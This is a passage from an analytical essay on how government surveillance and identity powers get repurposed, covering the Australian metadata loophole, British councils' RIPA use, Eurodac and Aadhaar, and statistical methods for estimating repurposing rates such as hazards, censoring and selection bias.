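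Part of the spread was deliberate. Sylvanus Vivian, the civil servant who designed the system, had studied an earlier National Register, which ran from 1915 to 1919. Ministers had wanted it mainly to find out how many men were available to fight. Their interest ended once they had the figure, 1,413,900 in England and Wales, and the public lost their cards. In 1934, Vivian concluded that a new card would need "parasitic vitality", meaning that people would keep it if they had to produce it in as many everyday activities as possible. His view fits Kornweitz's argument that designers build such systems to be repurposed, although the government's declared purposes included Vivian's plan to tie the card to rationing.

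The 1915 register also belongs in a count, as a power that officials seem to have left largely alone once they had their answer. Agar calls it a dismal failure, and as an identity system it was. It also suggests an awkward link between survival and repurposing. A register with one narrow purpose may end before anyone finds a second, and the connections that keep a register in use also bring in new users.

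### Australia's telephone and internet records

In 2015, Australia began requiring telecoms companies to keep metadata about their customers' communications for two years. Metadata shows things like who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. According to iTnews' *Gov to close long-running telco metadata loophole*, the scheme was intended to give only 22 law enforcement and security agencies access without a warrant. Many more bodies got access through an older law.

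That law is the *Telecommunications Act 1997* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). Under it, a telecoms employee who discloses protected information about customers can go to prison for up to two years, unless an exception applies. One exception, section 280(1)(b), allows a disclosure that is "required or authorised by or under law". An agency that already had a general power to demand documents, for example under a law about fisheries or building sites, could therefore use that power to ask a phone company for records.

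Reports disagree about how many bodies did so. Information Age's *Review slams dangerous metadata loophole* gives more than 80 agencies in addition to the intended 22, while iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access* gives over 100. Both figures probably come from the telecoms companies, whose industry body, Communications Alliance, published a list in *Government Must Support Security Committee Recommendations and Repair the Data Retention Regime* (2020). The companies compiled the first part, which has 80 entries, for a parliamentary committee in November 2018. The second part adds 27 bodies that had asked for data since then.

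However, the list covers every body that sought data, including those the government meant to have it. The Australian Federal Police appear three times, as the force itself, its Canberra branch and its professional standards unit. The immigration department appears five times, four of them for regional offices. Other entries are older names for agencies on the authorised list, such as Queensland's Crime and Misconduct Commission. The total is much lower without these entries.

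| | November 2018 list | Added by October 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 80 | 27 | 107 |
| Authorised agencies, with their branches and predecessors | 33 | 1 | 34 |
| Remaining entries | 47 | 26 | 73 |
| Remaining bodies once clear repeats are merged | 44 | 25 | 69 |

About 70 outside bodies is therefore a better figure than 80 or 100. It could be off by a few either way, since some departments changed their names or merged, and the Communications Alliance warns that both parts of the list may be incomplete. The authorised list has 14 entries, but one covers every state police force, so it comes to about twenty agencies, close to the 22 in the press reports.

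Even the corrected figure counts bodies that asked for data, whether or not they received it. The Communications Alliance points out that a company may no longer have the records by the time a request arrives, and that a single request can lead to several disclosures. The list does not record which law each body relied on, how often it asked or what it was investigating. A veterinary surgeons' board that sent one request in five years counts the same as a revenue office that sent hundreds. The list also omits the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity that press reports often give as an example of the loophole.

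Parliament of Australia's *Authority to access stored communications and telecommunications data* mentions the RSPCA in its account of the rules before 2015. Under those rules, any body that administered a law imposing fines or protecting public revenue could authorise a phone company to hand over records. More than 70 agencies did so in the year to June 2013, including local councils and the benefits agency Centrelink. A parliamentary committee had already recommended reducing the number of agencies, and the government presented its 2014 bill as a way to do this.

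Compared with this earlier practice, the Australian case looks more like a failed restriction than an expansion. There were roughly 90 users, about 70 outside bodies and 20 authorised ones, against "over 70" in 2012-13. But the older figure covers one year and the newer one about five, and a longer period includes more agencies that ask only occasionally, so the number of users in a typical year might have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

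Whether the purpose changed also depends on the baseline. John Stanton, who ran the Communications Alliance, objected that agencies were using the data to investigate offences as minor as littering. Littering is a new purpose if the baseline is the government's assurance in 2015 that a short list of serious investigators would have access, but not if the baseline is the law before 2015, which expressly covered fines. A coder might reasonably treat the duty to retain data as a new power and use the 2015 baseline, because companies had not previously had to keep everyone's records for two years.

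The agencies may also have been reading records that would have existed without the new duty. Andrew Hastie (2020), in *Parliamentary Speech*, presented the committee's review of the scheme and quoted its distinction between access under the retention scheme and access under the 1997 Act. After the two-year retention period, a wide range of agencies can use the older Act to access any records a company still holds, some of which companies keep for their own reasons, such as billing. Measuring how much the 2015 law contributed would require separating the records companies would have kept anyway from those they kept because they had to. In Volokh's terms, this is the difference between P(B | A) and P(B | no A), and the list of agencies can't be used to estimate it.

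Police figures have a similar limitation. The Australian Federal Police told the committee that they had used such data in 92% of counter-terrorism investigations and 87% of child protection investigations that began in one quarter of 2014. Those percentages show how often investigators of serious crimes used the data, but not how much of the data went to those investigations. If the force ran 50 terrorism investigations and thousands of minor ones, terrorism could account for a tiny part of all requests even if every terrorism investigation used the data.

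Before the law passed, the legal scholars George Williams and Keiran Hardy warned the committee that ministers could add agencies to the list of those authorised to access stored emails and texts, which might let councils and the tax office back in. In response, the committee recommended that the statute name the agencies and that any emergency addition lapse after 40 sitting days of parliament. Councils and other bodies instead got phone records through the 1997 Act, which those limits did not cover. Parliament had left that route open for agencies, although the same section of the Act now largely blocks civil litigants from obtaining data that companies hold only because of the retention scheme.

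The committee's 2020 review invited agencies that relied on section 280(1)(b) to justify the provision. Few replied, and according to iTnews their arguments did not persuade the committee. The Home Affairs department had denied that the provision was a loophole, which is fair as a description of its wording but not of its effect. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security's *Mandatory data retention improvements recommended* (2020) lists repeal among the review's 22 recommendations.

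On 20 February 2023, after a change of ruling party, the government responded to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security's report. It promised to repeal section 280(1)(b) and replace it with a provision that would limit access to named bodies, where access was necessary and proportionate. Section 280(1)(b) was still in force on 4 April 2025. The Parliamentary Library's *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) describes a later surveillance bill as a set of targeted changes to other laws, with the larger reform still in progress. Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications Amendment (Enhancing Consumer Safeguards) Bill 2025* (2025) amends the 1997 Act, but its summary covers company registration, industry codes and penalties. The Federal Register of Legislation carries a version of the Act dated 27 October 2026, which anyone citing the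 loophole as current law should check first.

The surveillance bill also shows why the label "function creep" should not be taken at face value. The Internet Association of Australia applied it to a plan to widen the use of intelligence from network activity warrants, which help agencies investigate criminal networks online. The plan would let defendants use this intelligence in court where a fair trial required it, and the independent monitor of national security law had recommended something similar. A coder could well record use by defendants as a new purpose, but the severity score for that part of the plan would probably be 0.

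### British councils and the dog walkers

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) governs covert surveillance by public bodies in Britain, including local councils. Through freedom of information requests, the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch found that 372 councils had carried out 8,575 RIPA operations over two years. A later survey found 9,607 operations by 345 councils over three years.

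The second total is larger, but it covers a longer period. The annual figure fell from about 4,290 operations to about 3,200, and the average per council fell from 11.5 a year to 9.3. The two totals can't simply be added, because the periods appear to overlap.

Councils also used the power unevenly, which the averages don't show. The Office of Surveillance Commissioners, the official inspectorate at the time, found that over half of councils had granted five or fewer authorisations. That is compatible with the campaigners' average of 9.3 if a minority used surveillance heavily. For example, if 55% of councils averaged three operations a year, the other 45% would have to average about 17. The inspectors' finding is therefore more useful to a resident who wants to know how likely her own council was to watch her. The inspectors and the campaigners may not have counted quite the same things,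 since one investigation can need several authorisations.

Big Brother Watch also reported that 26 of the 345 councils (7.5%) had used RIPA against dog fouling. That is not necessarily 7.5% of the surveillance. Dog fouling would account for 0.3% of the 9,607 operations if each of the 26 councils ran one, and 2.7% if each ran ten. Calculating the secondary-use share would require knowing the purpose of every operation.

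Surveillance for dog fouling may not have been a secondary use of RIPA, because the Act's text covered it. The Act allowed surveillance to prevent or detect crime, with no requirement that the crime be serious, and to prevent disorder. It named councils, which prosecute offences such as fly-tipping, benefit fraud and illegal sales to children, among the bodies that could authorise surveillance. Failing to clean up after a dog was also an offence. Newspapers often called RIPA an anti-terror law, and by that baseline nearly everything councils did with it would count as repurposing.

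It is debatable whether RIPA gave councils a new ability. Their investigators could already follow and film people before 2000. The Act gave them a procedure for authorising this, largely so that the surveillance would comply with the right to privacy in the Human Rights Act 1998. On this view, RIPA was closer to a safeguard than a power, and the complaint about dog walkers is that the safeguard was too weak. That complaint is still serious, because proportionality was supposed to be part of the test and most people would think it disproportionate to film a park in secret over dog mess.

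Some authorisations did fall outside the Act. In 2008, Poole council secretly watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful and that the council had lacked a proper purpose. This counts as repurposing under almost any baseline, but it is one operation among thousands, and nobody knows how many others would have failed the same test.

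In 2012, Parliament and the government introduced limits that many critics had assumed already existed. From November that year, councils in England and Wales needed a magistrate's approval to use these powers. They could use directed surveillance, which means covertly watching particular people outside their homes, only for offences that carried a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison or involved selling alcohol or tobacco to children. This excluded dog fouling, which carries only a fine. On the coding sheet, the 2012 change counts as a strengthening of safeguards and a narrowing of targets.

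Local Government Lawyer's *Powers of councils to obtain communications data to go under draft Bill* reports that the Home Office proposed to remove access to phone records from councils and hundreds of other bodies unless Parliament agreed that it was vital. Big Brother Watch called this a "pathetic compromise" because the same bill would have given the police greater powers. The bill never became law. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 later dealt with the kind of gap that Australia had left open. Its section *Abolition or restriction of certain powers to obtain communications data* repealed or limited general information powers that public authorities could otherwise have used to get records from phone companies without the companies' consent. Councils can still apply for such data under the Act's own rules.

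### The EU's count of requests

The European Union's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required phone and internet companies to keep metadata for six months to two years. According to the Independent Surveillance Review, Britain implemented it through 2009 regulations that set a twelve-month period, and the directive did not require companies to collect data they weren't already collecting. The directive's stated purpose was to make the data available for investigating, detecting and prosecuting serious crime, but it let each country define "serious".

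In its 2011 evaluation of the directive, the European Commission counted more than two million requests for data a year, using figures from nineteen member states. National totals ranged from under a hundred in Cyprus to over a million in Poland. Because the unit was a request, this was a count of uses, and it was far larger than Big Brother Watch's count.

The total of two million requests was a poor guide to how people used the data, though. The directive required governments to report how many requests companies met, how many they could not meet, and how old the data was, but not the type of crime, so the Commission could not break the total down by purpose. Comparing countries is also risky, because one country may count the same question sent to four phone companies as one request and another may count it as four.

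The Commission could, however, compare what national laws allowed. Ten countries defined serious crime in their legislation, for example by a minimum prison sentence, and four used the term without defining it. Eight allowed access for wider purposes, such as investigating any criminal offence, preventing crime or protecting state security. The unit here is a country's law, and the stage on the coding sheet is "authorised". Eight of the 22 countries, or 36%, had these wider laws, but the share of requests made for something other than serious crime could be higher or lower. Police might have used a broad law mostly for murders, or stretched an undefined term to cover shoplifting.

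The eight broad laws count as repurposing if the directive is treated as the original grant of power, because they went beyond its purpose, but not if each national law is treated as its own grant, because those laws had a broad purpose from the beginning. The EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down in 2014 because it interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary and set no adequate limits on access. Many national laws stayed in force, so data retention continued.

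### Dated additions to Eurodac and Aadhaar

The legal record for two large identity systems, Eurodac and Aadhaar, shows who added new purposes and when, information that the previous cases mostly lack. Eurodac is the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. Aadhaar is a twelve-digit identity number that the Indian government links to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. More than a billion people have one.

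| System | Date | Purpose or change | Who authorised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodac | 2000, in operation from 2003 | Baseline: finding which country must handle an asylum claim | Council of the EU |
| Eurodac | 2013, in effect from July 2015 | Investigating terrorism and other serious crime | European Parliament and Council |
| Eurodac | 2024, to apply from June 2026 | Controlling irregular migration, with support for resettlement and temporary protection | European Parliament and Council |
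| Aadhaar | 2009 | Baseline: a unique identity for residents, largely to deliver welfare | Executive notification |
| Aadhaar | 2016 | Welfare, plus other purposes under any law or contract | Indian Parliament |
| Aadhaar | 2017 | Income tax | Indian Parliament |
| Aadhaar | 2017 | Compulsory checks on bank accounts and mobile phone numbers | Executive rules and a circular |
| Aadhaar | 2018 | Partial reversal | Supreme Court |
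| Aadhaar | 2019 | Voluntary identity checks by banks and phone companies | Indian Parliament |
| Aadhaar | 2020 | "Good governance" uses by public bodies | Executive rules |
| Aadhaar | January 2025 | Wider services in the public interest, including those of private companies | Executive rules |

Eurodac is the easier case to code. Asylum seekers gave their fingerprints so that governments could tell whether they had already applied in another country. Ten years after the system began operating, the EU let police and Europol, its law enforcement agency, search the same fingerprints. Both the purpose and the users were new, so the change counts as repurposing, although it fits Koops's word "imperceptibly" rather badly because it went through the full legislative process in public.

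Under the 2013 regulation, police must first check other databases, such as their own fingerprint records, and must have reasonable grounds to think that a search will substantially help with a specific case. The 2024 regulation adds facial images, lowers the minimum age for collecting data from fourteen to six, and makes migration control an explicit aim. On the coding sheet, the first two changes would count as more depth and a new target. A coder who recorded both regulations only as "expansion" would lose the difference between them.

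Aadhaar is harder to code because its baseline was broad almost from the start. The 2016 law's full title refers to the targeted delivery of subsidies, benefits and services, which suggests a welfare system. But section 57 allowed the state, companies or individuals to use the number to establish identity for any purpose under a law or contract. A coder will therefore find several new purposes if they take the baseline from the title, but hardly any if they take it from section 57.

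In September 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar identity system for welfare and income tax by four votes to one. It struck down the part of section 57 of the Aadhaar Act that let private companies demand identity checks on the basis of a contract, and rejected the compulsory links to bank accounts and phone numbers. A coder can record these as new purposes that were in use before a court reversed them.

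The reversal was later undone in part. In 2019, Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed and had other ways to prove identity. Rules from 2020 allowed Aadhaar checks for good governance, and the amendment of 31 January 2025 extended this to private bodies that have government approval and whose services serve a listed public interest. The later checks are meant to be voluntary, so they are less severe than the ones the court rejected. But a study that ended in 2018 would have recorded a successful court challenge and missed the gradual return of private use by 2025.

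### One baseline rule for all six

A system counts as repurposed here if anyone used or authorised it for a purpose outside its baseline. As with the Swedish laws, whether these six cases meet that test depends on the choice of baseline and sometimes on whether a later law counts as a new grant. The result is therefore less settled than in most writers' lists, which treat all six as confirmed.

| Case | A reading that finds repurposing | A reading that finds none |
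|---|---|---|
| Wartime register | The government declared three purposes in 1939 | None that covers savings accounts and parcels |
| Australian metadata | The government promised access for a short list of serious investigators | The law before 2015 already covered fines and public revenue |
| British councils | The public understood RIPA as a law against terrorism and serious crime | The text covered any crime, apart from unlawful uses such as Poole's |
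| EU directive | The directive was for serious crime | Each national law set its own, broader purpose |
| Eurodac | The database was for asylum claims | Each regulation was a separate grant |
| Aadhaar | The system was for delivering welfare | The 2016 law allowed other purposes from the outset |

On the first reading, all six systems were repurposed. On the second, only the wartime register clearly was, and Poole was an isolated breach by one council. The best estimate lies between these. It seems too generous to treat every Eurodac regulation as a separate grant, because the police were searching fingerprints that people had given for asylum claims. It also seems unfair to councils to treat RIPA as an anti-terror law, which it never was. A reasonable coder might count the register, Eurodac and Aadhaar as repurposed, leave out the councils as a group, and mark the other two as disputed.

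That gives three to five out of six, but these six became famous because people complained about them, so the fraction can't be used to estimate the rate for powers in general. The published figures don't show what share of use is secondary either. Agar's thirty-nine and Australia's 107 count users or list entries, and the British and European totals don't sort operations or requests by purpose. Eurodac comes closest, because the 2013 regulation requires separate statistics on searches by the police and Europol, which can be compared with the searches for asylum claims.

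## From a list of cases to a rate

The six surveillance and identity systems give a numerator, the number of powers that officials repurposed. A rate also needs a denominator, the number of powers they could have repurposed. Many warnings about function creep have only the numerator. *Tracing app technology* (2021) claims that history has "proved" crisis surveillance prone to regular renewal or repurposing, but gives only one example, the Patriot Act. *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (2020) gives examples from more places, including police wristbands in South Korea and Hong Kong, and adds that "the list is growing by the day". Such a list can grow because officials misuse powers more often, because they have more powers to misuse, or because more people are looking for misuse.

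### Every grant of a given kind

Social scientists call this problem selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome under study. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three. Under her approach, a researcher testing whether repressing labour helps a country develop would choose countries without looking at their growth, rate how repressive each one was, and only then compare those ratings with growth.

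For public powers, the sampling frame is a list of every grant of a given kind, including those nobody wrote about. If the list is too long to code in full, the researcher can draw a random sample from it. The researcher has to set the rule for what belongs on the list before reading about what officials did with the powers.

American emergency powers already have something close to a sampling frame. In 2019 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, catalogued the 136 statutory powers that become available when the president or Congress declares a national emergency, and recorded every use it could find. About 67% of the powers had apparently never been invoked. In testimony to a Senate committee, Healy (2024) still put the figure at nearly 70%.

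The rate depends heavily on whether those unused powers are counted. If officials had repurposed nine of the 136, the rate would be 7% of all the powers but 20% of the 45 or so that anyone had invoked. A legislator voting on a new power needs the 7%, because she can't know whether anyone will ever use it. The 20% is more useful to someone worried about a power that a president has just invoked.

A catalogue of current law also leaves out powers that a legislature has repealed. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, show that even a dataset of all existing countries can mislead if the factor under study affected which countries survived. A list of surviving identity systems would omit Britain's register of 1915, which officials largely did not repurpose. It would also omit repurposed powers that were repealed after a scandal, so the estimated rate could be too high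 or too low. It is safer to start from every law a legislature passed in a given period, including those later repealed.

A few researchers have built frames across countries. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, assembled 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. This is a real rate because the 853 include uneventful cases, but it measures unlawfulness rather than repurposing. The working-paper version describes three ways to break the rules: declaring an emergency unlawfully, ignoring the constitution while it lasts, and prolonging it beyond the legal limit. A government may exceed that limit for its original purpose, or adopt a new purpose while staying within the law. *EmPower Data* (Stewart 2024), which records declarations of emergency and martial law from 1995 to 2022, is another possible starting point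 for recoding cases by purpose.

### Three rates from one set of records

Suppose a researcher has a complete frame of twenty inspection powers, and officials repurposed six of them. The twenty powers spent a total of 100 years in force before they were repurposed or repealed, or before the study ended. The logs record 100,000 inspections, of which 400 were unrelated to the purpose in the law.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
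|---|---|---|
| Share of grants ever repurposed | 6 of 20 grants | 30% |
| Secondary-use share | 400 of 100,000 recorded uses | 0.4% |
| Yearly hazard | 6 first repurposings in 100 grant-years | 0.06 a year |

Opponents of a new inspection power will quote the 30% and supporters the 0.4%. The 0.4% is the relevant figure for a business that wants to know whether tomorrow's inspection is genuine, though it could be misleading if all 400 irregular inspections were of newspapers.

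The secondary-use share is often impossible to calculate because nobody publishes the total number of uses. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the proposal for an identity system in China, includes public reports with aggregate statistics on how often authorities trace an agent's owner or order an owner's agents disabled. These reports would supply the denominator, but they would have to break the totals down by purpose to supply the numerator too.

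The hazard is the rate at which repurposing occurs among powers that have so far escaped it. It is the most useful of these rates for a legislator because it takes account of time. If the hazard stays constant, the chance that officials repurpose a power within T years is

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

where λ is the yearly hazard and exp(−λT) is the chance that the power gets through all T years with its purpose unchanged. With λ = 6/100 = 0.06, the chance is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%, over five years, and 1 − exp(−0.6), or about 45%, over ten. Simply multiplying 6% by ten would give 60%, which is too high because a power that officials repurposed in year two can't be repurposed for the first time in year seven.

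The ten-year figure is higher than the 30% in the table because the twenty powers were observed for an average of only five years each. By the same formula, having a law expire after five years would reduce the risk from 45% to 26%, provided the legislature doesn't renew it and officials don't hurry to use it before it lapses.

### Powers still in force

Suppose six of the other fourteen inspection powers were repealed with their purpose unchanged and eight are still in force. Officials may repurpose some of those eight next year. Statisticians call such observations censored, because the study ended before it could show whether the event would happen. Leaving the eight out would give a repurposing rate of 6 in 12, or 50%, while counting them as never repurposed would give 6 in 20, or 30%.

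The hazard calculation includes powers that have not been repurposed, counting each for as long as it has been observed. A power used only for its original purpose for seven years adds seven grant-years to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains that, similarly, an artificial joint that has not been replaced by the end of a study belongs in the analysis because it is known to have lasted that long.

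Raw shares can hide a large difference in timing. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes a lung cancer trial in which 81% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. The shares were fairly close, but the median time to relapse was 232 days in the first group and 402 in the second. Similarly, two safeguards could end with the same share of powers repurposed but differ just as much in how long they delay repurposing.

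Censoring affected the Brennan Center's estimate of how long American national emergencies last. Of the 62 declared under the National Emergencies Act by September 2019, 34 were still in effect, so its average of 9.6 years covers only the 28 that had ended. That average leaves out the longest emergency, declared over Iran in 1979. As the Brennan Center noted, including the open emergencies at their current length would also understate the true figure. Dividing the number of endings by the total years that all the emergencies had been in effect gives a hazard, which avoids both errors. If the 34 open emergencies had been running for twelve years on average, there would be 28 endings in about 677 emergency-years, or 0.041 a year. If that hazard is constant, the average duration is about 24 years.

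Even the start and end dates involve judgement. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies up to June 2026. Six are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", the first from 1983 and the last from 2001. One lasted seven weeks, and the 2001 one is still in effect. A coder could treat these as six separate grants or as one long grant with gaps, which is the same problem as choosing between the statute and the family in the Swedish case. If officials had repurposed the power once, the share of grants repurposed would be 17% counting six grants and 100% counting one. The hazard would hardly change, because the total time in force is the same.

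The standard methods for estimating a hazard assume that cases which drop out of a study would have had the same future as those that stayed in, and Clark and colleagues warn that the methods are not valid otherwise. A power drops out when it is repealed, and legislatures don't repeal powers at random. If they tend to repeal a narrow power once it has served its purpose, the powers left under observation will be the broad ones, and the estimated hazard will be too high for a typical new grant. The estimate will be too low if legislatures repeal powers that officials seem about to misuse.

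The assumption of a constant hazard can fail badly. Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977, and presidents used it for sanctions. According to Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), no president used it for tariffs until Donald Trump imposed them on nearly every country in 2025. The Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A study that closed at the end of 2024 would have recorded 47 years without tariffs under the Act.

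The change also extended beyond one statute. Goitein found surprisingly little abuse of national emergency powers before 2019, but then nine new emergencies in the first eight months of Trump's second term, most of them declared to get around Congress. Repurposing seems to depend heavily on who holds office, so a hundred grant-years spread over ten governments are better evidence than a hundred under one. A researcher can account for this by calculating a separate hazard for each government.

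The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medicine, does not assume a constant hazard. Each time a power is repurposed, the method multiplies the survival estimate by the share of powers under observation that were not repurposed. If officials repurpose one power while all twenty are under observation, the estimate falls to 19/20. If the next case comes when only eight are still under observation, the estimate is multiplied by 7/8, giving 83%. The method gives no estimate beyond the longest period observed, which is a drawback for anyone creating a permanent agency.

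### How a list inflates the rate

Without a frame, a researcher depends on the cases that others wrote about, and people write more about scandals than about agencies that did as they were told. The size of the resulting error depends on how much more likely a repurposed grant is to enter the list:

share on the list = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

where p is the true rate, a is the chance that a repurposed grant enters the list, and b is the chance that a quiet one does. Suppose there are 1,000 grants and officials repurposed 200 of them, a true rate of 20%. If 90% of the repurposed grants and 15% of the quiet ones enter the list, it will contain 180 repurposed grants and 120 quiet ones. A reader who takes the list at face value will see a rate of 60%.

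Only the ratio of a to b matters. Here it is 6, which turns true odds of 1 to 4 into apparent odds of 6 to 4. Dividing a list's apparent odds by the ratio gives the true odds. Coders could reasonably count three to five of the six surveillance and identity systems as repurposed. With a ratio of 6, the true rate for such systems would be between 14% and 45%, and with a ratio of 20, between 5% and 20%. Nobody has measured the ratio, and six cases would be too few for a reliable estimate even if somebody had. A researcher could estimate the ratio by drawing a random sample of powers from the statute book, coding them, and checking how many of the repurposed and quiet powers appear in the literature on function creep.

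Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects. Doctors and patients send in reports when something goes wrong, and rarely when nothing does. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The reports are still valuable as warnings, and so are lists of repurposed powers, which show what can go wrong and how.

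### Secret powers and closely watched ones

Even a complete frame can give too low a rate, because some repurposing goes undetected. Suppose officials repurpose 40% of an intelligence service's powers and outsiders discover a quarter of these cases, giving a recorded rate of 10%. If food inspectors repurpose 15% of their powers and auditors catch 80% of the cases, their recorded rate is 12%, higher than the intelligence service's even though they repurpose a smaller share.

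*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) notes that medical studies using active monitoring and checklists report substantially more side effects than those that wait for patients to mention them. The difference can be large enough to make comparing the studies meaningless. A count of zero is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people were covered. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary in a city. If 99% of residents respond and none report a burglary, the city is probably safe, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

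Differences in detection may explain a puzzling result about emergencies. In the dataset of 853 declarations, autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. But in *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that better rule of law went with a higher risk. Democratic governments may have behaved worse under pressure, or had stricter rules to break. But strong courts also make it more likely that someone will establish that an emergency measure was unlawful. Researchers can't separate these explanations by comparing rates unless they also measure how hard anyone looked for violations.

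The coding sheet needs a field for scrutiny, such as independent audits, court challenges and freedom of information requests. Researchers can then compare rates among powers that have faced similar scrutiny. If a power operates in secret and nobody has audited it, the coder should enter "unknown" and reserve "not repurposed" for powers that somebody has checked.

### Small samples

Few sampling frames will contain hundreds of well-documented powers. Suppose a researcher draws ten granted powers at random, follows each for ten years, and finds that officials repurposed six. The estimated rate is 60%, but with only ten cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

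A Beta-binomial estimate makes the uncertainty explicit. The researcher first states a prior, which is a judgement of how plausible each possible rate was before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After k repurposings in n grants, the updated beliefs follow a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and their average is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

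If six of ten grants were repurposed, the estimate is 7/12, or 58%, the proportion the researcher would get by adding one repurposed grant and one that was not repurposed to the sample. The central 95% of the distribution runs from about 31% to 83%. A politician who quotes "about 60%" without that range is claiming far more precision than ten cases can support.

The prior affects the estimate when there is little data. Someone who expected about one grant in five to be repurposed might use a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4, and would then estimate 7/15, or 47%. With 60 repurposings in 100 grants, the two priors would give 60% and 58%, so the choice would hardly matter. Partial pooling makes the choice less arbitrary by basing the prior on other classes of power.

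The hazard of 0.06 is just as uncertain. If repurposings are independent, six events in 100 grant-years are compatible with a hazard from about 0.022 to 0.13, so the ten-year risk could be between 20% and 73%. The uncertainty is greater if several of the six occurred under the same government.

Sometimes the count is zero, and supporters of a power may conclude that it is safe. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the highest rate that is still compatible with such a record. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper 95% limit of

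1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of twenty grants has been repurposed, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of repurposing is about 14%. The common shortcut of dividing three by the number of cases gives 15%. Twenty such grants rule out a rate of 30% fairly convincingly, but not one of 10%. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 grants with no repurposing.

The length of time each grant has been in force matters too. If the twenty grants had been in force for only four years each, the 14% would be a limit on the four-year risk. The same record, 80 grant-years with no events, is consistent with a hazard of up to 0.037 a year and so a ten-year risk of up to 31%. When a drug trial reports no harm, Loke and colleagues sensibly advise asking how carefully the investigators looked for it.

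### The misuse a grant adds

Deciding whether to grant a power requires more than a perfectly accurate rate of misuse. Volokh's test uses the difference between the probability of misuse if the power is granted, P(B | A), and if it is not, P(B | no A), so the researcher has to subtract the misuse that officials would have committed under other powers.

The subtraction only works if B is an outcome, such as tariffs that Congress never approved, rather than "repurposing of this Act". Officials can't repurpose an Act that doesn't exist, so the second definition would make P(B | no A) zero and attribute all of B's probability to the Act.

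The tariffs of 2025 are a good example. After the administration lost twice in court, a *Foreign Policy* journalist cited by the Cato Institute speculated that it was considering section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. No president had used that clause, which allows tariffs of up to 15% in a balance-of-payments emergency and keeps Congress from intervening for up to five months. Without the 1977 Act, a president set on tariffs would probably have tried this route or another.

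Suppose the hazard of such tariffs is 0.06 a year with the 1977 Act on the books and 0.04 without it. Over ten years the risks are 45% and 33%, so the Act adds 12 percentage points. But the tariffs under section 122 would be smaller and shorter. If they did half as much damage, and tariffs under the Act did one unit, the expected harm would be 0.45 units with the Act and 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.16, without it. The Act would then add 0.29 units, well over twice what the difference in probabilities suggests, because misuse of the substitute power is much less harmful as well as somewhat less likely.

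Refusing a grant doesn't always remove the temptation, since officials sometimes claim powers that no law gives them. Goitein reports that Trump threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control of Washington's police, although none of the 137 powers that such a declaration now unlocks concerns the police force. He also claimed constitutional authority to override asylum laws. Examples like these raise our estimate of P(B | no A). The difference P(B | A) − P(B | no A) can be negative if a new law with firm limits replaces a vaguer one that officials were already stretching.

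To estimate P(B | no A), a researcher needs cases without the power. *When Democracy has a Fever*, by Lührmann and Rooney (2019), compared sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75%. These are relative increases, so the absolute increase depends on the starting level. A 75% increase would add three percentage points if the yearly risk without an emergency were 4%, but only 0.3 if it were 0.4%.

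The comparison also can't show that emergencies caused all of the difference. A democracy in serious trouble is more likely to declare an emergency, and also more likely to decay even without one. Lührmann and Rooney write that emergencies may be a symptom of democratic decline as well as speed it up. It would be more convincing to compare countries that faced similar crises with and without emergency powers, or to follow the same agency before and after it gained a power.

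### Grave and trivial cases

American emergency powers vary widely in seriousness. One lets members of the Coast Guard act as notaries, and another lets the president suspend a ban on testing chemical and biological weapons on unwitting people. Misuse of emergency powers varies as widely. The Brennan Center reports that in 2017 Trump used the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to address a chronic shortage of Air Force pilots. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt's government interned more than 100,000 Japanese Americans.

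If a researcher found fifty cases like the pilot shortage and one like the internment, almost all of the 51 cases would be administrative shortcuts. Adding up severity scores helps little. If each trivial case scored 1 and the grave one scored 3, the total would be 53, and the internment would account for less than 6% of it. The scores only rank cases by seriousness, so a 3 may be more than three times as bad as a 1.

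A separate row for each level of severity avoids the problem. The figures below are invented, and the ranges assume that cases are independent.

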